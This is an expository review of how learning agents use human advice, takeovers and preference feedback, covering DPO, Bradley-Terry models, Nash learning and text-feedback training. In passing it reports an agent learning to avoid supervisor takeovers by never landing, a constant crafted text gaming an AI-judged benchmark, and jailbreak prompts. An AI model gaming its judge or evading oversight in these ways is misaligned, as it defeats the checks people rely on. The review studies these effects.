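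A learning agent can store a recommended action as ordinary experience and judge it by the reward that follows, instead of treating it as the right answer. Moreira and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to sort objects by colour and shape from camera images. Before training, the arm took 1,000 actions to fill its memory with experience. One version chose all of them at random. In a second version a person chose the last 100, and in a third a previously trained agent did. All three then learned from the rewards that had followed those actions, so a bad recommendation would have been an example of what not to do. Both advised versions completed the task earlier and made fewer mistakes than the unadvised one.

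### When to give advice

People have limited time and patience, so researchers often give a simulated adviser a budget, which is the maximum number of times it can advise. Moreira and colleagues list five ways to use it. The adviser can give all its advice at the start, spread it out at intervals, save it for important states, step in only when the learner is about to make a mistake, or try to predict those mistakes.

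One common measure of a state's importance is the difference between its best and worst action values. On Fido's middle tile, going forward is worth 9 and the flowers are worth 0, so the difference is 9. On the door tile, going in is worth 10 and stepping back is worth 8.1, since he can still return, so the difference is 1.9. An owner who can give advice only once should therefore give it on the middle tile. This calculation requires knowing the action values, which a program may have but a person can only estimate.

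The agent can also ask for advice, but asking more often can make the answers worse. Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who faced a stream of questions from a learning agent became bored and frustrated, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching.

Moreira and colleagues warn that too much advice may also stop the agent from discovering alternatives. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the related concern that a heavily guided agent may perform well only in situations close to those its teacher showed it.

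### Are people better at advising or at judging?

Bignold and colleagues asked 20 university students with no experience of machine learning to train the simulated car that has to rock between two hills. Ten gave advice by pressing a key for left or right, and the car obeyed. The other ten judged the car's last action by pressing a key for yes, which added 1 to its reward, or no, which subtracted 1. Before starting, everyone read an explanation of the best way to drive the car. They had half a second to respond to each step, though they could adjust this, and they stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

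The advisers were almost twice as accurate as the evaluators, and their accuracy varied much less from person to person. They also persisted for longer, giving input on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). They responded on almost twice as large a share of the steps where they could have done so (p = 0.11). On average, 66% of the evaluators' responses were positive, the same bias towards praise that Thomaz and colleagues found with Sophie.

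The statistical evidence is weaker than Bignold and colleagues suggest. Because the sample is small, they accept p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, which is exactly the p-value of the weakest result they accept, on how well people felt the car followed their advice. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and number of steps remain significant, but the difference in the rate of responding does not.

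Bignold and colleagues think the evaluators were inaccurate mainly because people respond late. In this task, the best action stays the same until the car changes direction, so a "left" that arrives one step late is usually still correct. A late "no" is applied to the next action, which is close to random in an untrained car. The errors fit this explanation, since the advisers erred mostly in the states where the best action changes, while the evaluators' errors had no obvious pattern.

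If this is right, a person's consistency C depends partly on the kind of input the designer asks for. Students from the same population, with the same explanation of the task, gave much worse input through yes and no keys than through left and right keys. An agent that estimates C for each person should therefore estimate it separately for each kind. The designer may also be able to raise C by asking for a different kind.

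The gap would probably shrink in a task where the best action changes at every step. It might also shrink if the agent paused after each move, as Pac-Man did for Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers. The students knew the solution, so the experiment didn't test people who can recognise a good result but don't know how to reach it, and who may therefore only be able to judge.

The experiment was not designed to compare how well the cars learned. Bignold and colleagues cite Griffith and colleagues' work as evidence that agents learn faster from recommended actions than from evaluation. But Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, received "right" and "wrong" labels, so their study compared different uses of the same kind of input. A recommendation does carry more information, since choosing one of eight actions conveys three bits and a yes or no conveys at most one.

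### When the advice is wrong

An obedient agent acts on bad advice at once, so mistakes do more harm than they do with labels. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* tested this with simulated advisers. When the adviser spoke on a quarter of the steps, more consistent advice generally led to more reward. Varying how often the adviser spoke made little difference by comparison, though more advice slightly lowered the reward when consistency was poor. Moreira and colleagues note that an agent with an inconsistent adviser can do worse than one that learns alone.

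Obeying advice helps an agent only while the advice is right more often than the agent's own choices. Suppose Fido chooses the right step with probability p on his own, and his owner advises him on a quarter of his steps. Her advice is right with probability C (its consistency), and he always obeys it. He is then right with probability 0.75p + 0.25C. If C is 0.6 and Fido is a beginner choosing among three actions at random, her advice raises his accuracy from 33% to 40%. Once he is right 95% of the time on his own, the same advice lowers it to 86%. Even a mediocre adviser can therefore be useful early on, but the agent has to stop obeying once p exceeds C.

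In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) set three goals for a method of taking advice. It should accept advice in any form, leave the best policy unchanged even if the advice is bad, and speed up learning if the advice is good. In their tests, the advice is a number for each action, such as +1 for moving right or down, so it is closer to a rule than to a running commentary.

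An earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), appeared to meet all three goals. It turns the advice into an extra reward of the safe form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), learning the potential Φ while the agent trains. According to its proof, the agent could ignore Φ when choosing actions as long as Φ started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found that this was wrong because the extra reward shifts each action's estimated value by the current Φ, not by its initial value, so the bias remains.

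They proposed an alternative called PIES, for policy invariant explicit shaping. PIES never changes the reward. The agent learns its ordinary action values Q from the environment and keeps a separate estimate of what the advice favours. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q + ξ × (value according to the advice)

where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of attempts. Suppose Fido is on the middle tile and a malicious neighbour offers 10 points of advice for stepping into the flowers and nothing for anything else. Once Fido has learned the true values, the methods compare as follows.

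| Method | Going forward | Flowers | Fido's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's reward only | 9 | 0 | Forward |
| DPBA | 9 | 10 | Flowers |
| DPBA with the missing correction | 9 | 0 | Forward |
| PIES, ξ = 1 | 9 | 10 | Flowers |
| PIES, ξ = 0.5 | 9 | 5 | Forward |
| PIES, ξ = 0 | 9 | 0 | Forward |

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a two-by-two grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The DPBA agent never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. The corrected version did, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Because the potential keeps changing during training, the correction can take away more than the advice added. PIES found the best route even with the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in the pole-balancing task. Bahrpeyma also reports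 that DPBA can change the best policy and that PIES does not under its stated conditions.

The guarantee for PIES is weaker in practice than it sounds. Any influence that fades to nothing leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent keeps learning afterwards, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much time the agent wastes before then. Behboudian and colleagues also chose the fading speed to suit the advice. In the small grid, ξ reached zero after about 5 attempts with the bad adviser and about 50 with the good one. A person training a real agent would have to guess the right speed. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this weakness and proposes that the agent learn how far to trust the advice.

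PIES also adds up future advice as a reward maximiser would, so the agent could fall into a positive reward cycle while ξ is high. The method needs a reward from the environment too, because an agent that has only its owner's advice would have nothing to guide it once ξ reaches zero.

### Taking over the controls

A person supervising a robot can also give advice by taking the controls until the trouble has passed. This shows the robot both when the person stepped in and what actions they took.

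When a person takes over from a robot, methods can learn from the person's actions, the timing of the takeover, or both. HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, copies the actions and ignores the timing, so the robot may learn to correct mistakes without learning to avoid them. RLIF uses the timing, penalizing the robot whenever a person takes over. Sirius uses both. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius treats takeovers as corrections and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot, and it weights the robot's stored experience accordingly.

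Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain why the timing of takeovers alone is not enough. A takeover is evidence that a behaviour should stop, but not of what should replace it. In one of their tests, a simulated supervisor stopped a spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, the spacecraft learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Similarly, if Fido's owner grabs his collar only when he heads for the flowers, Fido can avoid this for ever by staying on the first tile.

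RIFT adds a penalty for departing from the policy the robot had before the takeovers began. That policy supplies the knowledge of the task that the takeovers lack, and the spacecraft learned to land. RLIF did worse when takeovers came late, but RIFT coped with the delay. When the starting policy was learned only from the takeover signal, however, RIFT barely improved on that policy's success rate of nearly 50%. Knowledge of the task has to come from something other than the takeovers, as it does when an agent tries to tell an unreliable teacher from a reliable one. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs.

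*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied takeovers by eight people with teleoperation experience, who supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. The researchers trained a separate agent on each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's actions and the people's.

The actions that people interrupted were about as good as the ones they let pass. Takeovers instead came after the robot had stopped making progress over several steps, so a takeover is poor evidence that the last action was wrong. Part of this pattern may come from the procedure, in which people stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. The timing of takeovers is also hard to predict. The best model's takeover predictions were right only 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for a model based on the quality of the last action.

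The person's corrective action was often no better than the robot's own. Depending on the participant and task, the human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when they began. These figures probably understate the quality of the human corrections somewhat, because the reference agent may have learned a different solution. For example, someone who reaches for an object from the left can be right even if the agent has learned to grasp it from the right.

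Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover. This treats the person's input as a form of reward, but the bonus doesn't pass back to earlier steps. If it did, the robot would learn to value the bad situations that led to the takeover. In tests without this safeguard, performance fell as the bonus grew. The robot also weakly imitates the person's actions, and the influence of the bonus fades as takeovers become rarer.

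On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. On a harder task, putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket with a two-armed robot, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while the strongest competing method never succeeded. In simulations, methods that copy the supervisor's actions were competitive when the simulated supervisor was perfect, but fell furthest behind Q-OIL when the supervisor was weakest.

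Other recent work also does not assume that human takeovers are correct. Because even experts make mistakes, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) lets the robot follow people more closely in some states than in others. It reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, a leading method that adds takeovers to the robot's stored experience and learns from the task's reward.

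People also tend to hand back control late. *AutoIntervene* (2026) explains that a takeover that continues after the robot has recovered fills the training data with situations the robot could already handle, which dilutes the correction. Its system returns control automatically once the robot is back in familiar conditions, and had a higher average success rate across seven tasks than letting the operator decide.

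*UniIntervene* (2026) automates part of the supervision, and reports 57% fewer human takeovers and 8.6% higher average success than HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned program chooses when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as a backup. This saves a lot of human effort, but the timing of a takeover then reflects the program's estimate of trouble. A method that infers what people want from the timing would need to count only the takeovers that people make.

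## Feedback as evidence about a hidden goal

When a supervisor takes the controls, a robot can learn how to act in that situation and also infer what she probably wants from her decision to step in. An agent that does this still has a reward function, but only the person has access to it. The agent treats praise, corrections and takeovers as evidence about that function rather than as the reward itself.

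### Choices that reveal a goal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for many kinds of human input. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and each option stands for some behaviour of the agent. If the person's reward function is r, the probability that she picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′)

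where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The number β describes how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she always chooses the best.

To use the formula, a designer has to decide what options the person had and what each one stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two walks she saw. In a correction, such as pushing a robot's arm, the options are all the pushes she could have made, and each stands for the robot's planned movement, smoothly bent to pass through the new position. With a label, the options are praise, which stands for what the agent did, and criticism, which stands for what she had expected it to do. This allows for policy-dependent feedback, since her expectations can rise as the agent improves.

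Suppose Fido considers two goals equally likely. His owner may want him in the house, in which case a walk is worth 1 if it ends indoors and 0 otherwise. Or she may only want the flowers left alone, in which case a walk is worth 0 if he tramples them and 1 otherwise. With β = 2, three signals have the following probabilities.

| What the owner does | Options | If she wants him in the house | If she wants the flowers left alone |
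|---|---|---|---|
| Scolds him for staying on the first tile, when she expected the direct walk | Praise, scold | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Prefers the direct walk to trampling | The two walks | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Tugs him forward to the door as he turns towards the flowers | Tug forward, tug back to the first tile, do nothing | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Multiplying down each column gives 0.61 for the house and 0.21 for the flowers, so Fido is now 75% sure that she wants him indoors. The comparison provided no evidence about her goal, since both goals favour the direct walk. Doing nothing is one of the options in the last row, so her silence would also have been evidence.

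Fido treats praise only as evidence about the goal, so he has no reason to pace just to get more of it. The same calculation can combine different kinds of input, each with its own β, and the agent can choose which kind to request. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most informative input early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

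The inference depends on the list of candidate goals. Fido's owner probably wants him indoors *and* her flowers intact, but that combination is not on his list. If a wheelbarrow blocks the path and the only way in is across the flowerbed, he would trample it, acting on his 75% estimate. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

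The formula also assumes that people err mainly when the options are close in value. Suppose the direct walk is 5 points better than the detour under one goal and 5 points worse under another. With β = 2, a single choice of the detour favours the second goal by about 22,000 to 1, even if the owner pressed the wrong button. Under Advise, with a consistency of 0.8, one wrong label shifts the odds by a factor of only 4.

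### Literal and communicative teachers

People behave differently when they know that a learner is watching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that knows it may use the pavement and watches someone walk to learn whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is forbidden, the person uses the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person goes where she wants and uses grass and pavement equally often, while a communicative person, whom Milli and Dragan call pedagogic, deliberately walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

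Now the robot sees her on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden, because a literal person would be on the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed. If it assumes she is communicative, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. That certainty is justified if she is communicative, but if she is literal, the robot is wrong whenever the grass is allowed. The opposite mistake, reading a communicative person literally, only leaves the robot less sure than it could have been.

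Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Their argument has three steps:

1. A communicative robot is by definition the best partner for a communicative person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal robot with a communicative person.
2. A communicative person adapts to a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person does.
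3. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a communicative robot with a literal person.

A communicative robot with a literal person therefore comes last, and it can never do better than a literal robot with a communicative person.

Milli and Dragan then tested this on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid towards a goal, and each of three tile colours could be safe or make them lose points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others also earned what a learner scored after watching them. Milli and Dragan measured how often a robot inferred the right reward function. As the proof predicts, the communicative robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with communicative people. The literal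 robot also did slightly better than the communicative robot with people who were trying to teach, which the proof did not predict, but that difference was not significant.

One reason is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were acting for themselves, but the communicative model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the communicative model 70% of the time, the communicative robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The communicative robot was still 97% accurate when every simulated teacher blended the two styles equally, so differences between people reduced its accuracy more than a blend within each person did. But even at 90% it would have beaten the literal robot, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways,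 which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

Milli and Dragan gave the communicative robot the blended model, which predicted people's demonstrations far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. They show how this can happen with a small example. Three teachers have goal 1, and two of them send the signal x while one sends y. Six have goal 2, and two of them send y while four send z. One model of the teachers matches these proportions exactly. The other swaps the proportions of y and z for goal 2, which makes the observed signals only a quarter as probable. After the ambiguous signal y, the accurate model rates both goals equally likely, while the inaccurate one gives goal 2 a probability of two thirds. Goal 2 is the true goal for two of the three y's, so the inaccurate model gives the true goals a higher joint probability, 4/27 against 1/8.

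The paper's calculation has 8/81 where it should have 4/27. That error would reverse the conclusion, but the conclusion holds with the correct value. The example also depends on the learner starting with equal probabilities for the two goals when one is twice as common. With the right starting probabilities, the accurate model would do better.

These experiments used demonstrations, so they don't directly test how to interpret praise. Their results agree with Loftin and colleagues' finding about silence, that making the wrong assumption about a trainer's habits was much worse than making none.

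### Comparing two answers

The most common human input for language models is a comparison. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The usual assumption about the choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is Jeon and colleagues' formula with two options:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, raters should choose A 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters.

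Standard training has two stages. First, a reward model learns scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Each answer counts as a single action with nothing after it, so the model can't collect reward by repeating a cycle of actions, but it can still exploit errors in the scores.

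Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, remove the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, adjusts the language model directly so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other. This looks like policy feedback, but the derivation starts from a reward:

1. The standard goal is to maximise the average reward r minus k times the distance from the starting model, where k sets how costly it is to drift.
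2. That problem has a known solution. The best model writes answer y with probability π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/k) / Z, where π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model, r(y) = k × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + k × ln Z.
4. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z, which nobody can calculate in practice, cancels out.
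5. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices that contains only the two models. DPO adjusts π until the choices in the data are as probable as possible.

For example, suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B and the starting model writes each equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. With k = 1, the best model writes A four times as often as B, and with k = 0.5, it does so sixteen times as often. DPO reaches the same model without calculating the reward difference.

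In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat standard reinforcement learning at summarising, at single replies in a dialogue and at controlling the sentiment of text. They also proved that any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to some language model in step 3, apart from a constant for each prompt that has no effect. An answer's reward is how much more likely it has become since training began. DPO therefore saves the work of training a reward model, but it can represent only preferences that a reward model could too.

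### Slips and answers without opinions

The Bradley-Terry model is fairly robust to random slips. Suppose raters all agree that A is better than B and B is better than C, but they press the wrong button one time in ten. They will then pick the better answer 90% of the time for every pair. No set of scores can reproduce this, because scores that give 90% for A over B and for B over C imply 99% for A over C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 84% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 96% for A over C, which still puts the answers in the right order.

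A mistake on an obvious pair has a strong effect on DPO, which gives more weight to a comparison the more it contradicts the model. If the model already favours A over B by 3 points, a mistaken vote for B has about 20 times the effect of a correct vote for A. If one vote in ten is mistaken, the two effects balance when the difference is about 2.2 points, so the model still favours A, but less strongly than it should.

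Inconsistency in real ratings is unevenly spread. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of scores for AI responses, and found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 25 of these the content gave no basis for a preference. One rater scored a "Hello" and its polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater had no settled opinion about the greeting, so a reward model trained on those scores would be fitting noise.

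In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If the consistent raters are right, a model that treats rating errors as cancelling out around a true score will therefore learn harm scores that are too low.

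Somebody who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, so apparent consistency could come partly from how people use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether filtering raters by consistency would produce a better reward model. They accept that comparing two answers is sometimes easier than the value judgements they studied, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

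### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a question has a brief answer, a thorough one and a funny one. A third of raters rank them brief, thorough, funny. Another third rank them thorough, funny, brief, and the rest funny, brief, thorough. Two thirds of raters then prefer brief to thorough, two thirds prefer thorough to funny, and two thirds prefer funny to brief. Each rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, that no set of scores can reproduce. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same score, as it would if the raters had no preference.

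Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, scores that agree with the majority on every pair exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In a simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings of three answers produced a cycle. Under a common model of random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

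That result assumes that no answer is more than a fixed number of times as appealing as any other, which is plausible for poems but less so for arithmetic, where nearly everyone rejects the wrong answers. Cycles can also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the cycle doesn't affect a model that writes the fourth. Under the same assumptions, however, they show that an answer that beats every other becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows.

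One person can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons, for example if a rater judges one pair by accuracy and the next by tone. Psychologists have long debated how often people have such circular preferences.

Cycles appear in the data companies use to train reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that they typically come from near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, from subjective tasks with several good answers, and from groups of raters who disagree. Its pipeline keeps the Bradley-Terry model and uses a trusted reward model to correct or down-weight comparisons that create cycles. This is reasonable for near ties, but where groups disagree, it discards real opinions to make the scores fit.

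Other datasets cannot contain cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences, mostly from a collection that infers them from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the collection records the later one as preferred. The scores put the comments in a single order, so the recorded preferences cannot form a cycle, whatever the voters thought.

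### Groups who disagree

A reward model can also mislead when there is no cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study cases where raters' choices depend on something the reward model cannot see, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each alternative.

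The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% over B, 55% over C | 55% |
| B | 45% over A, 100% over C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% over A, 0% over B | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the reward model puts B first. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 45%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, and a method that estimates each rater's reliability would not necessarily detect the lies, because they are consistent.

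Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users, most of whom come from wealthy families. When it mentions the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, 80% of users would rather see something else. If the mention is worth −1 point of usefulness to each of these users and 10 points to each of the other 20%, its average value is 1.2 points, but it loses the comparison by four to one. If people gave honest numerical ratings, a model that learned to predict the average rating would favour mentioning the grant. Numerical feedback can therefore be better than comparisons when a minority has much more at stake.

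The designer may not be able to tell that raters fall into groups with different preferences. If 60% of comparisons favour a brief answer, 60% of people may firmly prefer it, or everyone may lean slightly towards it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot distinguish these cases when nobody knows which rater made which choice, and that distinguishing them would require raters to rank three or more answers.

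Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that some hidden factor is splitting the raters. They trained it on comparisons by two groups, one looking for helpful answers and the other for answers that refused harmful requests. The method detected the split without data on which group had made which comparison. When the researchers gave more weight to the low end of each range, the reward model was much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

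### Looking for answers that beat their rivals

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) go further in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and stop scoring answers one at a time. They train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. The model can learn circular preferences because it doesn't have to give each answer its own score. They then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy, which is the Nash equilibrium of a contest between two language models.

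For the brief, thorough and funny answers, the equilibrium is to give each one a third of the time. A model that always gave the same answer would lose two thirds of its comparisons against one of the other two. The mixture is also stable. In a similar example, Munos and colleagues show that a tiny change in the sizes of the groups makes a model that fully maximises reward switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium barely changes.

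During training, the language model writes one answer, and a blend of the current model and the starting model writes another. If the preference model gives the first answer a better than even chance of being preferred, training makes that answer more likely. Otherwise, training makes it less likely. A penalty also discourages the model from moving away from the starting model. The preference probability serves as the reward, but it measures how an answer compares with what the model would otherwise write, so it is closer to the advantage in COACH than to a fixed score.

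For groups who disagree, this isn't always an improvement. Liu and colleagues prove that when one answer beats every other by majority vote, the equilibrium always gives that answer. In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium would always choose A, which 45% of raters rank last, while the Borda count would choose B, which nobody ranks last. The equilibrium would also drop the Pell Grant. A lottery among three answers is fair to three groups, but each user still gets a less preferred answer two times in three. A chatbot that asked users whether they wanted a brief answer or a funny one would do better.

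The experimental results are encouraging but don't settle which approach is better. When Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, their best version won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained in the standard way, with another language model as the judge. They caution that the two approaches relied on different learned models, and that they did not set out to show that theirs was superior. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites the same win rate but notes that finding an equilibrium is a harder optimisation problem than maximising a score. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports competitive results for a newer algorithm in artificial games and in language model training. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes preference models such as GPM, which can represent cyclic preferences and require little enough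 computation to compare many answers at once.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed independent test. It reimplements Direct Nash Optimization, a method that approaches the equilibrium in rounds. In each round, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, writes one more and rates them all. The language model is then trained with the DPO formula on only the pairs of answers whose ratings differ by a wide margin. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare answers and adjusts for their length. Mistral 7B Instruct's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

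Tsai and colleagues also tested a version that accepted a pair only if the answer from the teacher, the stronger model, had won. This version and others that left out parts of the method scored 6 to 10 points lower than the full method. So accepting pairs in which the student's answer was better helped.

However, these gains provide little evidence about circular preferences. GPT-4o rates each answer separately, which puts the answers in a single order, so preferences among a prompt's answers cannot be circular within a round. The DPO formula also assumes a reward. Tsai and colleagues say the practical method doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees. They also note that SimPO, an ordinary method that gives each answer a single score, had reached 44.7% with a similar Llama model on the public version of the benchmark, which uses a different opponent and judge.

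Their results come from single runs in 2024, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour models trained on the judges' own output, and that a program that always returned the same specially crafted text scored 86.5% on the public benchmark. A win rate from one AI judge also does not measure whether a method serves people who disagree with one another.

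## Written feedback in the training of language models

A written sentence can convey much more than a rater's choice between two answers, which conveys at most one bit, however carefully the rater read them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the average of twelve numbers that add up to 96, and it divides 96 by 10 and answers 9.6. A score of zero shows only that the answer was bad, while the comment "There are twelve numbers, so divide by 12" identifies the mistake and gives the correction.

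Scores are also uninformative when a model rarely succeeds. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that, under simplified conditions, a model that solves a fraction ε of its problems needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to get a reliable signal from the score. The model they trained initially solved one in 1,000 Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would make about 1,000 attempts for each success, but written criticism can teach it something after every failure.

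Written feedback doesn't change a model by itself. If a user types a criticism into the chat, the next answer may improve, but the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes, stay the same, so the next user gets the same mistake. Standard training needs either a text to imitate or a number to maximise, so the designer has to turn the feedback into one or the other. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of the feedback this conversion keeps, from training on the full critique to comparisons that reduce it to a single number.

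### Training on the revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used the simplest route. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts.

1. The model writes a summary.
2. A person writes what is wrong with it.
3. The model receives the post, the summary and the criticism, and writes improved versions.
4. A scoring program picks one of these, and training makes the model more likely to write it when it sees only the post.

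The researchers wrote the criticism themselves and reported that training on revisions worked better than training on the first summaries. In a follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), many annotators wrote the criticism. Revisions that used it had a win rate of 63.9%, compared with 59.4% for revisions without it. But after training on 100 revisions, the model beat human-written summaries 19.6% of the time, the same rate as after training on first summaries. The two studies also differed in how they chose the revisions, so the change of critics may not explain the different results.

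Song and colleagues turn this method into reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a critic comments, and the model uses the comment to answer again. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the second answer as a reply to the question alone, depending on whether its reward is above or below the average reward of the first answers. If two of eight first answers were right, the average is 0.25, so a correct revision gets a weight of +0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25.

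The usual method would compare each revision with the average of all the revisions. If good criticism made them all correct, none would beat the average and the model would learn nothing. With eight revisions that are each 95% likely to be correct, this would happen about two times in three.

Training on revisions that a model writes in response to criticism is biased, because the model would rarely have written them without the criticism. An unbiased method would weight each revision by the ratio of its probability without the criticism to its probability with it. This weight is a product of the ratios for each word, so it can become very small. If each of 100 words is 10% less likely without the criticism, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Song and colleagues got more stable training and better results by leaving out this weighting.

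A second method trains the model to predict the criticism each answer will receive, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can then criticise its own drafts without outside feedback, though the gains from this levelled off after a few rounds.

The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the criticism. The baseline was GRPO, a standard algorithm in which the model writes several answers to a question and becomes more likely to write those that beat the group's average reward. In the two-turn version, the model also sees the criticism and earns reward for its second answer. The table shows how well each model did on its first answer, with no criticism available.

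| Test | Before training | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | Training on revisions | Predicting the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
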